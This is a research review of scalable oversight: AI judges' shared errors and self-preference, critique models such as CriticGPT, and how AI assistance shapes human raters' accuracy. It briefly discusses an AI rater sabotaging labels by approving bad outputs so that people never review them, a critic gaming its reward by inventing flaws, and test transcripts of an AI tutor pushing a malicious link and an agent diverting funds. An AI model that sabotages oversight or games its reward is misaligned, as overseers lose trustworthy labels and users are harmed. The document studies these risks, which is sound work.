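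They then had nine AI judges mark other models' answers without access to the correct answers. Judges gave higher marks to models whose errors resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. One judge, the largest of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models in the study, marked as correct 71 percent of the answers from a small Qwen model and 67 percent of those from Meta's much larger Llama 3.1 70B. On a multiple-choice version of the same questions, the small model scored 41 percent and the Llama model 51 percent.

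Goel and colleagues also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the same trend. It also describes a Google model and a Writer model that gave the same wrong answer on more than 99 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between the two. Choosing a rater from another company therefore does not guarantee that its errors are independent of the policy's.

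A vote among several AI raters has the same limitation. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on legal questions. On average, 87 percent of the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option. A majority vote of all 15 scored 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, although for 98.4 percent of the questions at least one model was right.

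### Do AI raters favour their own side?

An AI rater may also favour its own responses or those of a related model. This is hard to measure, because a good model will often be right to prefer its own answer. One solution is to compare the related judge's verdict on a response with unrelated judges' verdicts on the same response. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this with four families of open models and 9,312 judgments, in which no judge rated its own output. Responses from a Qwen model, for example, had a win rate of 62.0 percent with the Qwen judge and 54.4 percent with the other three. All four families showed a preference of 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points for responses from their own family, which persisted after the researchers controlled for human judgments of quality.

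Familiarity may partly explain the preference. Judges found responses from their own family easier to predict word by word, and allowing for this reduced the estimated preference by 61 percent. The models also changed their verdicts in 55 percent of pairs when the two responses swapped places, so a developer should show each pair in both orders, whichever judge it uses.

Self-preference also appeared on medical questions. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model had written each answer reduced the bias by about eight percent, so hiding the names is not much of a safeguard. Removing the scoring rubric did not reduce the bias.

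This can matter even when the policy and the rater are different models from different families, if the policy learned from the rater's outputs. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of a smaller model on each set of answers. The three large models, or teachers, then judged the copies against each other. For each pair of teachers, the researchers calculated how far each copy's win rate with its own teacher as judge exceeded its average win rate with the two teachers, as a percentage of that average. If each copy won 60 percent of comparisons judged by its own teacher and 40 percent of those judged by the other, the score would be 20 percent. On a set of 500 hard prompts, the GPT-4o and Gemini pair scored 29 percent with one small model and 37 percent with another. The GPT-4o and Llama pair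 scored close to zero, so the effect is not universal.

Other researchers doubt that self-preference is as common as such results suggest. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a judge may choose its own wrong answer because the question is too hard for it. It proposes measuring how often the judge picks a wrong answer from a different model of similar ability, and counting as self-preference only how much more often it picks its own. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges appeared to favour their own work, but the effect was not significant once the analysis controlled for quality. The judges varied widely, however, so some may favour their own work even though the average effect was near zero.

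The evidence that AI raters favour outputs from related models seems good, but the size of this preference depends on the models and the task. A developer can measure it by having the intended rater and an unrelated one judge the policy's outputs, then comparing both sets of judgements with trusted labels. An AI rater's accuracy on other models' outputs is a poor substitute, because it leaves out the errors that the rater and the policy share.

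### The case for keeping human raters

If AI raters keep improving, h − a may fall below zero on every group of items a developer can identify. Jain and colleagues give three reasons to expect people to remain useful: capability, values and trust.

The capability argument is that people will probably keep some strengths that AI lacks, even where AI is better on average. A policy that learns to exploit an AI rater's weaknesses would also have to exploit people's, which are different. The findings on shared errors support this, because they suggest that a person's errors are more independent of an AI rater's than a second AI's errors are. But this independence only helps if the person is right often enough, and on most of Xu and colleagues' tasks people were not.

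The argument from values is that people are by definition more accurate than AI about what people want. Charlie Steiner disputed this in a comment on a summary of the research by Bridgers, Jain and colleagues. He argued that people's answers depend on how and when they are asked, and that people sometimes reject their earlier answers on reflection. A capable AI should also be able to predict how people would judge a new situation, so developers can't assume it will be ignorant of human behaviour.

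Bridgers replied for the co-authors that they did not mean that any group of raters will describe its values correctly. They meant that an action can't be in line with human values if nobody would endorse it even under the best conditions for judging. People could therefore deliberate carefully instead of giving quick ratings. They might answer and debate a series of questions, then criticise a set of principles that an AI drafts from their answers.

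Steiner agreed that people are the source of information about human values, but disagreed that the solution is to make their judgments more accurate. He argued that people stay inconsistent even in neutral settings, and that snap judgments may be part of what they value. Their conclusions also depend on what they have read, and it is unclear which reading list is right. He would rather have AI learn an account of human values that allows for such inconsistency. If an AI could accurately predict what a committee would say about a proposal, the committee would not need to meet. He added that a real committee is easier to manipulate than a predicted one.

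In their second reply, Bridgers and colleagues asked how anyone would know the predictions were accurate. Somebody would have to check them against what people actually say, and keep checking as values change. This is a good answer to the claim that human input could become unnecessary, but it supports much less human rating than the original argument did, because checking predictions takes only a sample of human judgments and the AI could provide the rest of the labels. Their reply also doesn't settle which human judgments should count when people contradict themselves.

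The argument from trust is that a capable AI rater might sabotage the ratings. People can too, but institutions have long experience of guarding against human sabotage. Confidence-based hybridization is a poor defence against sabotage by an AI, because the AI's confidence determines which items people see. The AI could keep a bad output from human review just by approving it in nearly every sample. People would need to rate some items that the developer picked at random, including ones on which the AI was certain.

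Manifund's *human ai complementarity for identifying harm*, a funding page for a follow-up to Xu and colleagues' study in spring 2026, describes plans to collect conversations in which both people and AI identify harm less than 70 percent of the time. Members of the Google DeepMind team have left to found Sampura Research, a nonprofit with an initial $11 million grant from Coefficient Giving. It plans to spend its first six months building better judges, which may be human, AI or a mixture. One reader of the announcement asked how Sampura would score judges on matters where reasonable people disagree, such as emotional dependence on AI companions.

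## AI critiques that point raters to flaws

When developers divide the rating between people and AI, people still judge their share without help. An AI can also write critiques that point these raters to possible flaws. For example, a critique might suggest testing a median function on the list 1, 2, 3, 4.

### Training a critique model

A general-purpose model will criticise a response if asked, but it may complain about trivial points or flaws that don't exist. Developers can train a better critic in five steps:

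1. Collect responses with known flaws, either by having people find flaws in real responses or by paying them to insert some.
2. Have people write critiques. Somebody who has inserted a bug describes it as if they had caught it in a review.
3. Train the model to imitate these critiques.
4. Have the model write several critiques of each new response, and have people rate them.
5. Train a reward model on the ratings, then use reinforcement learning to train the critic against it.

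OpenAI developed the method in two studies. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues trained a model, without reinforcement learning, to imitate human critiques and predict which ones people would find helpful. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues added reinforcement learning and training on deliberately inserted bugs to produce CriticGPT, a critic based on GPT-4.

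Critiques are easier to rate when the answer contains a deliberately inserted bug. Many real answers contain no serious flaw, and raters often can't tell whether an obscure criticism is right. When raters know where the bug is, they can see whether a critique found it, and McAleese and colleagues found that they also agreed with each other more often. Critics trained without inserted bugs did much worse. To keep the bugs subtle, the researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts.

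The drawback of inserted bugs is that they differ from the mistakes models make. CriticGPT learned not to report many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. Models may also handle their own errors differently. In *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), reasoning models could recover from errors that researchers inserted into their reasoning, but corrected fewer than 2 percent of their own mistakes. *FLAWS* (2025) inserts errors into scientific papers automatically, which costs less than paying people but doesn't solve this problem. Developers should therefore also test a critic on flaws the policy itself produced.

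### The first large test

Saunders and colleagues had people look for flaws in summaries of one aspect of a text, such as the setting of a story. Some worked alone, while others saw up to eight critiques from a model, which they could adopt, edit or ignore. With this help, people found about 50 percent more flaws. They edited only 15 percent of the critiques they adopted. Most of the additional flaws were minor, often omissions, but some were more serious.

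Some of these extra criticisms could have been wrong. To check, the researchers had people write summaries with a deliberately hidden flaw. Raters found the flaw 45 percent of the time with help and 27 percent without it. The writers judged 71 percent of the criticisms from assisted raters to be valid, against 73 percent from unassisted raters, so help increased the number of criticisms with little loss of quality.

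Critiques also lowered the average rating of model-written summaries from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7, but the study had no trusted labels to show whether the lower ratings were more accurate. The researchers had also tried having people compare answers, which is closer to what preference labels require, but found that task harder to work with. The study is now out of date as a measure of what AI can do, because its models resembled GPT-3 and the summaries took people at most about ten minutes to judge.

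### The gap between detecting and explaining flaws

A model may be able to tell that a response is poor without being able to point out the flaw. Saunders and colleagues measured this gap by using the same model to choose between two answers in two different ways:

- For detection, the model estimates the probability that each answer contains a flaw, and the researchers take the answer with the lower probability.
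- For explanation, the model writes a critique of each answer. A person judges whether each critique is valid and how serious the flaw is, and the researchers take the answer with the less serious flaw.

They then measured how often the chosen answer was better than an ordinary answer from the model. A random choice wins 50 percent of the time, and a perfect choice between two answers wins 75 percent of the time if there are no ties in quality. If detection scored 65 percent and explanation 60 percent, the gap would be 5 percentage points.

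A flaw that the model detects but can't explain may still get past the raters. If the model could explain every flaw it detects, raters could see all of those flaws, though not the ones it misses.

Models were better at detecting flaws in summaries than at explaining them, and the gap was about the same for small and large models. On artificial tasks with known answers, models were also better at detecting flaws in logic puzzles, but they were better at explaining flaws in addition and reading-comprehension questions.

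The measure can err in either direction. Explanation has an advantage because a person checks the critiques, so the model can offer criticisms it has little confidence in. Detection can benefit from irrelevant clues, such as the style of a writer whose summaries are often poor. A detector's score is also not an upper limit on what a critic can explain. McAleese and colleagues trained separate models to detect inserted bugs, and in the tenth of cases where the largest of these was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the bug about 54 percent of the time.

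More recent critics still have trouble explaining flaws. In *LEDGE* (2026), a critic for AI-generated images asked for changes to 53 percent of faulty images, but named the right error and object in only 39 percent. In *ProReviewer* (2026), an AI reviewer of scientific papers found 27 percent of inserted errors. It recorded some of the other errors in its working notes but left them out of its final review. These omissions should be easier to fix, because the developer can show raters the notes.

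### CriticGPT and its human partners

McAleese and colleagues compared CriticGPT with contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each critique. CriticGPT caught many more inserted bugs than they did. Other contractors, who did not know who had written each critique, preferred model critiques to human ones more than 80 percent of the time.

The researchers also used real ChatGPT bugs that a person had already caught, which were easier for people to find. The table shows how often contractors preferred the first critique to the second.

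| Comparison on real bugs | Preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT over a person alone | 62.8% |
| A person with CriticGPT over a person alone | 60.4% |
| CriticGPT over ChatGPT | 62.7% |

People working with CriticGPT started from its critique and could delete, edit or add comments. Their critiques covered about as many serious problems as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer invented bugs and trivial complaints, though still more than critiques by people working alone. So people improved CriticGPT's critiques mostly by removing bad comments, and seldom by finding bugs it had missed.

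CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT training data, mostly not code, that a first rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique agreed 24 percent of the time that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second raters gave substantially lower ratings to only 6 percent of supposedly flawless answers. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first covers only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem. Some raters may also have accepted criticisms that were wrong.

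In the study's most direct test of labelling, contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard programming problem was correct, without running the code. An early critic did not significantly improve their accuracy. The researchers suspected that the critic had too little computing power for the task, because ChatGPT had needed many attempts to solve each problem, while the critic wrote only one critique of each solution.

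OpenAI said in *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) that it was starting to bring critics like CriticGPT into its labelling work, and acknowledged that bugs the critics invented sometimes led raters to make mistakes. The CriticGPT results are also dated, since they come from a GPT-4 model reviewing short pieces of code.

### Finding more bugs or inventing fewer

A critic that makes more comments will find more bugs, but it will also invent more. McAleese and colleagues controlled this trade-off with a search procedure that needs no further training:

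1. Make the critic quote part of the answer and comment on it, and sample four versions.
2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Make the critic continue each of these with another quotation and comment, again in four versions.
4. After four rounds, there are 28 critiques (4 + 3 × 8). Choose the one with the highest value of: reward score + length setting × number of quoted passages.

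Suppose a critique with two comments has a reward score of 1.5 and one with five comments scores 0.9. If the length setting adds 0.1 for each comment, the totals are 1.7 and 1.4, so the procedure selects the shorter critique. If it adds 0.3, the totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so the procedure selects the longer one.

The researchers did not know which setting would produce the best labels, because they would have had to collect labels and train a model for each one to find out. But a developer can estimate how much checking raters would have to do under each setting. The numbers below are invented and assume 100 responses that each contain one bug.

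| | Short critiques | Long critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Comments | 120 | 250 |
| Comments that identify a real bug | 60 | 75 |
| Bugs the rater would otherwise have missed | 40 | 50 |
| False alarms | 60 | 175 |
| False alarms per extra bug | 1.5 | 3.5 |

Switching from short to long critiques finds only 10 more bugs and adds 115 false alarms. That is 11.5 false alarms per extra bug, compared with the 3.5 that long critiques seem to produce. If raters wrongly accept one false alarm in ten, the switch also adds about 11 or 12 nonexistent bugs to the labels, more than the 10 real bugs gained.

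The ratio of false alarms to real flaws gets worse when most responses are sound. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026), a study of AI judges in educational software, found that a false-alarm rate of even 1 percent can overwhelm human reviewers when real failures are rare. If 10 responses in 10,000 have a serious flaw, a critic that catches all 10 and wrongly flags 1 percent of the rest will produce about 100 false alarms, or 10 per flaw. CriticGPT's main tests used only code with known bugs, so they don't show how well it would work when flaws are rare.

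Checking comments also takes time. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes a randomised trial at Meta in which code reviews took 5.5 percent longer when reviewers could see AI-written fixes, because reviewers felt responsible for checking them.

### Critics still invent flaws

AI critics have improved since CriticGPT, but false alarms remain a problem. *RTLReviewBench* (2026) found that AI reviewers of chip designs rarely missed bugs but often rejected correct designs. Asking for the reasoning before the verdict helped more than any other change the researchers tried. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) categorizes the reasons models give for rejecting correct code, which include crashes predicted without evidence and speed requirements that the task didn't include.

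Invented flaws seem to be more serious in some tasks than in others. In *PRISM* (2026), a test of AI reviewers on scientific papers, one system invented about 3.6 percent of the flaws it reported and another about 16.2 percent, but all of the invented flaws were minor. AI reviewers can make much worse mistakes when they look for security flaws. *Refute-or-Promote* (2026) describes a case in which more than 80 AI agents, including some told to argue against the finding, unanimously endorsed a nonexistent vulnerability in the encryption software OpenSSL. A single practical test disproved it. The same paper reports that the software project curl closed its reward programme for bug reports after AI-generated submissions pushed the share of confirmed reports below 5 percent.

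Having more AI reviewers agree is therefore a poor substitute for running the code. If a test can show whether a criticism is correct, the developer should run the test before a rater sees the criticism.

### Newer critics for human readers

OpenAI put avoiding false alarms first when it built a successor to CriticGPT that reviews proposed changes to software. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues' *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025), a comment is worth showing only if its expected benefit is greater than its expected cost:

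P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm > 0

Suppose an uncaught bug wastes 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm does harm equivalent to another 5 minutes. A comment with a 20 percent chance of being right has a net value of 12 − 5 − 4 = 3 minutes, so it is worth showing. At 10 percent, the net value is 6 − 5 − 4.5 = −3.5 minutes.

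The reviewer can search the whole codebase and run code, which helped it find more serious problems with fewer false alarms. Programmers at OpenAI changed their code after 52.7 percent of its comments. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) found that 300 open-source projects adopted only 16.6 percent of AI suggestions, a significantly lower share than for human suggestions. Neither figure measures how accurate the comments were.

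Trębacz and colleagues use a different kind of critic for training, where they prefer false alarms to missed errors. A critic built for one purpose may not suit the other.

In the largest recent human evaluation of critiques, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging 2,960 criticisms that AI and human reviewers had made of 82 scientific papers. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 met the study's standards for correctness, significance and evidence on 60.0 percent of its criticisms, compared with 48.2 percent for the best human reviewer of each paper. Part of the difference may be because the AI reviewers had to be more selective. They could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained almost nine on average.

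AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but about 26 percent of the AI criticisms raised issues that no human reviewer had mentioned. Between pairs of AI reviewers, 21 percent of criticisms overlapped, compared with 3 percent between pairs of people, so a second AI critic will probably add less than a second person would. The study supports using AI critiques alongside human ones, but it did not test whether people who read AI critiques judge papers more accurately.

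### Critiques of critiques

If a critique is too hard to judge, a critique of that critique might help. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, tested this with 32 people on five sets of 64 multiple-choice questions. Some people answered the questions, others compared two answers, and others compared two of those comparisons. On school mathematics, accuracy rose from 66 percent at the first level to 83 percent at the second and 91 percent at the third.

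However, the later participants had more material to work from. On average across the five sets, the third stage scored about 1.6 points higher (one question in 64) than a majority vote among people at the second stage that used the same amount of labour.

The researchers then gave people answers and critiques written by AI. On harder mathematics questions, people working alone scored 44 percent and the larger of two models scored 63 percent. People scored 69 percent after reading two of the model's answers, 70 percent when they also saw its critiques, and 66 percent with a further layer of critiques. On an English test, people scored 67, 64 and 72 percent with the same three levels of help. The AI material clearly helped people, but adding critiques did not reliably help them more. The researchers had also removed questions that the model always got wrong, where people would most need to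 resist its advice.

When AI took over every role, the extra layers mostly failed to improve on the first answers. One model chose the correct answer 98.4 percent of the time after reading two correct answers, but only 1.1 percent of the time after reading two wrong ones. These were fairly small models from 2024, but the result is a reason to check whether a model that critiques critiques does more than repeat what it reads.

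### Critics that replace the rater

Much recent work uses critiques to train AI without a person reading them. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, trained a reward model that lists the problems in a mathematical proof before scoring it 0, 0.5 or 1. At first, they rewarded the model only for matching experts' scores, so it could earn the reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing the problems it listed.

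They closed it by training a second critic to check whether the problems were real and justified the score, then multiplying the first critic's reward by the second's rating. The average rating rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the scores were no less accurate. Because training rewarded the first critic for high ratings, experts' judgments of the listed problems would be stronger evidence than this increase.

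At first, the critics helped human labellers, who reviewed the problems listed in several analyses. In the last two rounds of training, the critics replaced the labellers. The first critic analysed each proof several times, and the second voted on whether the problems were real. If enough analyses with the lowest score passed this check, the proof received that score. If no analysis found a real problem, the proof received a 1, which is full marks, even if it had a flaw that every analysis missed. Shao and colleagues report that these labels agreed well with experts' judgments, and the final model scored 118 out of 120 in a university mathematics competition.

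Other methods reward a critic for its effect on another model. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025) uses the share of revised answers that are better than the original as the reward. *Critique-RL* (2025) trains critics in two stages to tell good answers from bad ones and to give helpful feedback. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a model that scored 40 percent on competition mathematics raised a stronger model's score from 71.7 to 75 percent. *Critique-Coder* (2025) rewards a model for correct critiques to improve its own programming.

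These results provide little evidence about human raters. A critique can prompt a model to try again and succeed even if a person could not tell whether the criticism was right. A model may also follow a bad critique if no person is there to reject it. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) gives the example of a geometry problem whose correct answer was 17. An AI reviewer cited a real theorem to argue that the number had to be smaller, and the model changed its answer to 7.

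## What the assistant should show the rater

A critique gives raters the AI's opinion of a response. An assistant can also give them the material behind that opinion, such as search results and quotations, and leave them to form their own. The difference matters most under hybridization, because people then rate the items the AI is unsure about, and its opinion of those items is often wrong.

### Ten ways to present a fact-check

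Jain and colleagues compared several kinds of help, using the same fact-checking AI that served as their AI rater. The AI splits a sentence into separate claims and searches the web for evidence on each. It then selects quotations, explains what they show, and gives a verdict on each claim and on the whole sentence. A program checks that the quotations match the search results word for word.

The AI's output always has the same parts, so the researchers could hide some of them. They formed ten groups of about 72 people each, all of whom could do their own research online. One group had no help from the AI. Another saw the AI's search results, and a third saw the search results and the quotations. Six groups saw different combinations of reasoning, verdict and confidence. The last group saw two full analyses, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate.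 Every assisted group saw warnings that the material could be misleading.

The table shows the average accuracy of individual raters, in percent, on the 280 sentences that hybridization sends to people. The AI was right on 60.5 percent of these.

| What raters saw | All sentences | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 67.3 | 71.3 | 61.5 |
| Search results | 68.7 | no clear change | no clear change |
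| Search results and quotations | 73.3 | 79.3 | 64.0 |
| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 69.8 | 86 | about 45 |
| Two opposed arguments | 64.9 | no clear change | no clear change |

A figure caption in the paper gives unaided accuracy as 69.3 percent, but only 67.3 percent fits the separate results for sentences the AI got right and wrong. The paper does not give the 45 percent directly, but it can be calculated from the other two numbers in that row.

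Quotations without a verdict were the only help that clearly raised overall accuracy (p = 0.023). This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the researchers compared nine kinds of help with the same unaided group. If none had any effect and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 19 percent chance of at least one result this strong. The evidence that verdicts with reasoning did harm when the AI was wrong is much stronger (p < 0.001).

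### Why a verdict both helps and harms

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict moved towards its answer whether or not it was right. Their accuracy rose by about 15 points on the sentences the AI got right and fell by about 16 points on the others. Weighted by the number of sentences in each group, these changes add 8.9 points to overall accuracy and subtract 6.5, for a net improvement of only about 2.4 points.

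With effects of this size, a verdict helps raters on average if the AI is right more than about 53 percent of the time. If the AI were right on 90 percent of items and the raters' accuracy in each column stayed the same, raters would score about 82 percent with the verdict and 70 percent alone. The assistant would look very useful, even though the AI would be more accurate without the raters. A developer who tests an assistant on all items may therefore choose a form of help that does little good on the items people actually rate.

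Quotations helped raters when the AI was right and did no measurable harm when it was wrong. One likely reason is that when an AI finds the right page but misreads it, a rater who sees the page without the AI's verdict may still read it correctly. Search results alone made no clear difference, perhaps because raters had to pick out the relevant passages themselves.

Showing the AI's confidence did not prevent over-reliance. Raters who saw only the verdict and the confidence score did significantly worse than unaided raters on the sentences the AI got wrong, even though the score showed that the AI was unsure. Paying for accuracy did not prevent it either. Raters whom Jain and colleagues showed the reasoning and verdict and offered a bonus still did much worse on the AI's errors than unaided raters offered the same bonus. The bonus also narrowed the advantage of quotations. Raters scored 72.4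 percent with them and 68.9 percent without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

None of this help saved time. Every form of it made rating slower, and raters who saw only search results took the longest.

### Evidence and explanations in other studies

*To Believe or Not To Believe* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) also found that people miss more errors when the help includes a judgment. Its 162 participants checked answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from three articles on wildlife conservation. About 30 percent of the answers were false. One group could read the whole article, another saw three paragraphs selected by a search program, and the third saw an AI-written explanation of the answer.

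| | Whole article | Three paragraphs | AI explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per answer | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Overall accuracy (%) | 85.7 | 83.1 | 80.8 |
| Answers accepted (%) | 71.5 | 64.7 | 86.5 |
| False answers caught (%, calculated) | 74 | 81 | 40 |

The differences in overall accuracy could be chance, but people with explanations caught far fewer false answers. The last row follows from the two above it. The study probably exaggerates the problem, because the researchers told the AI to justify every answer, including the false ones. When the answers were lists or summaries, people did better with the whole article than with an explanation. Three paragraphs may leave out something that a summary should have covered.

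Showing raters an explanation alongside the evidence may make them less likely to check the evidence. In *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026), 208 people decided whether to use an AI's verdict on a news claim or ask for more research. They could click to open the evidence, and most considered it the most useful information they had, but they opened it less often when the AI also gave an explanation. The people who trusted the AI most tended to rely on its explanations, while those who trusted it least tended to rely on the evidence.

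Explanations can work well on other tasks. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports a test with questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The AI alone scored 60 percent. People who saw only its answer scored 48.5 percent, and those who also saw its explanation scored 72.5 percent. Those who saw explanations avoided 47.5 percent of the AI's errors, a larger share than people given any other kind of help in the study.

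A plausible reason for the difference is that an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the reasoning, so a careful reader can find the faulty step, while someone reading a summary of web sources cannot see what the AI left out. If this is right, explanations should be safer for short proofs or functions than for factual claims, but the studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

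### Whether evidence produced the 91.3 percent result

Hybridization works better with a majority vote than with individual ratings, but the ten groups had too few ratings per sentence to take a majority vote. Jain and colleagues therefore repeated the test of search results and quotations with 264 people. On the 280 doubtful sentences, individual raters were right 75.1 percent of the time and the majority vote was right 84.5 percent of the time. With the AI rating the other sentences, combined accuracy was 91.3 percent, compared with 87.7 percent for the AI alone and 89.3 percent for hybridization with unaided people.

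People rated 14.6 percent of the sentences and were 24 points more accurate on them than the AI, which gives a gain of 3.5 points. The improvement over 89.3 percent amounts to about 37 sentences, and it is unclear how much of it came from the quotations. The unaided ratings come from the first round, when raters were new to the task. The repeat test was open to everyone who had taken part before, so its raters had more practice as well as the quotations.

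A later round with the same pool of raters allows a fairer comparison. All the combined figures below use majority votes.

| Who rated the 280 doubtful sentences | Combined accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| First round, no help | 89.3 |
| Repeat test, search results and quotations | 91.3 |
| Later round, no help | 90.3 |
| Later round, search results and quotations | 90.5 |
| Later round, quotations, reasoning and verdict | 89.3 |
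| Later round, the same with confidence | 88.9 |

In the later round, quotations added only 0.2 points, or about four sentences. Hybridization with unaided practised raters came within a point of the 91.3 percent, and some of the remaining difference may be due to the number of votes, since the later round had only 3.6 ratings per sentence. Practice probably accounts for much of the improvement in the 91.3 percent result that seemed to come from the quotations. The case for hybridization itself is stronger, since practised raters without help still improved on the AI alone by 2.6 points.

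Showing raters the assistant's full output, including its confidence score, did more harm as the raters improved, because better raters would have got more answers right on their own. On the doubtful sentences, practised raters were right 74.1 percent of the time without help and 70.0 percent with the full output.

The later round doesn't show that the assistant had been useless. Many raters in that round had taken part in earlier ones, some with AI help, and they may have learned from the assistant where to look for evidence. To test this, the researchers would have had to give one group practice with the assistant and another group the same amount without it.

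### Two likely answers, or a question in parts

Xu and colleagues tried two other aids on 122 test items with low AI confidence. In the first, raters saw the two answers GPT-5-mini ranked most likely, each with a short explanation. In the second, GPT-5-mini split the question into parts and answered them, and people helped with the parts where its confidence was below 0.8. The model then combined the answers into a final one. The table shows average accuracy, in percent.

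| | All 122 items | AI right (46) | AI wrong (76) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 28.4 | 43.5 | 19.3 |
| Two likely answers | 38.3 | 60.9 | 24.6 |
| Question in parts | 26.3 | 35.8 | 20.5 |

With two answers to choose from, people were right slightly more often than the AI, which was right 37.7 percent of the time. About two-thirds of their improvement came from items the AI got right, and the improvement on the other items could be due to chance. When the AI was wrong, people adopted one of its suggestions 61 percent of the time. They were right in 22 percent of those cases, compared with 29 percent when they rejected both suggestions.

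The benefit is also smaller under majority voting, where accuracy rose from 35.2 to 38.5 percent, a difference of four items. On the full test set, hybridization scored 69.3 percent with or without this aid.

Showing raters a second answer may not stop them from accepting the first too easily. Xu and colleagues noticed that people tended to settle on the first suggestion even when the second was right. A developer could at least show the two answers in random order, so that raters can't assume the first is the one the AI ranked higher. Suggestions seemed to help most when they made checking easier, such as by giving people something specific to look for in a long story. On tedious puzzles, people sometimes accepted a wrong suggestion instead of working through the problem.

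Splitting the question had very uneven results. Majority-vote accuracy rose from 45 to 55 percent on web-search questions, which often require several facts that people can look up separately, such as the year of one event and the person who took office that year. On questions about long stories, accuracy rose from 37.5 to 62.5 percent, but people answered almost none of the parts and the AI alone also scored 62.5 percent, so the apparent gain over unaided people came mostly from the AI. On graduate-level science questions, accuracy fell from 50 to 8.3 percent. Each group had only 12 to 20 items, so the exact percentages mean little.

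The method got all 17 deception transcripts wrong. In one, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a student to click on a malicious link, and GPT-5-mini turned the transcript into ten questions about gardening, the subject of the lesson. None was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. In another, an agent moved money to an unauthorised account, and the questions were about spreadsheet columns and payment checks. GPT-5-mini was confident in all its answers, so people had nothing to correct.

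Better instructions might fix this failure. Xu and colleagues suggest having the AI ask whether the assistant's behaviour in each part of the transcript fits its stated goal, or showing raters the whole transcript with suspicious passages highlighted. The general risk is harder to remove, because raters who see only the parts can't notice that the AI has left out the main question. It seems safest to show raters the original item as well and have them give the final verdict.

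### When raters know the AI's answer

Hiding the AI's verdict does not help if raters already know it or can guess it. Recchia and colleagues studied this situation in both their experiments. They were concerned about confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports existing beliefs.

In the first experiment, participants gave answers and probabilities before and after talking to GPT-3.5. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both possible answers before the conversation. The AI's initial answer was right on three of each person's four questions.

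The opposing arguments made people less deferential. After the conversation, the odds they gave to the AI's answer had roughly tripled on average, compared with a fivefold increase in the other group. Someone who began at 50 percent would end at about 74 percent instead of 83 percent. Final accuracy was 73 percent with the arguments and 69 percent without them, but the planned tests found no clear overall benefit. People who had read both arguments did better on the questions the AI got wrong, but the researchers had not planned that test in advance.

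Participants correctly answered 72 of the 192 questions that the AI had initially got wrong. In 20 of those cases, the AI gave the correct answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught the AI contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning the AI from several angles. A more capable model may contradict itself less, so this strategy may stop working.

In the second experiment, the freelancers gave an estimate for each question at the start, another after reading GPT-4's answer and reasons, and a third after doing their own online research. Half also received a list of AI-written questions to investigate, such as the exact meaning of a Lojban word.

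People who had the lists of suggested questions were no more accurate overall than people who did not. Among the first 67 participants, those with the lists did slightly but significantly worse. This difference disappeared among the other 39, who received $15 for each correct answer and slightly different instructions. Experts judged only about 40 percent of the suggested questions likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, so better suggestions might have helped.

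After their research, people in both groups were more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias: people who find support for one of the AI's claims may become more confident in its conclusion, even if that claim was never in doubt. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't rule out others. The questions were hard, and some of what people found online may have supported the wrong answer regardless of what they had read first.

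Ten other people researched the same questions without AI help and averaged 73 percent, about the same as everyone else. Two of them scored 90 and 88 percent, higher than any of the 106 people who saw the AI's answers, while another two scored 50 and 58 percent. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, but the range suggests that choosing better researchers may matter more than what the assistant shows.

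### Opposed arguments as a form of debate

Showing raters the case for each answer is a simple version of debate. In Jain and colleagues' test, it prevented over-reliance on the AI but did not help raters on the sentences the AI got right. The test may have underestimated debate, because the researchers had not trained the AI to argue for both sides. Debate also gave raters about twice as much text to read as the next longest kind of help, so some may have ignored the arguments.

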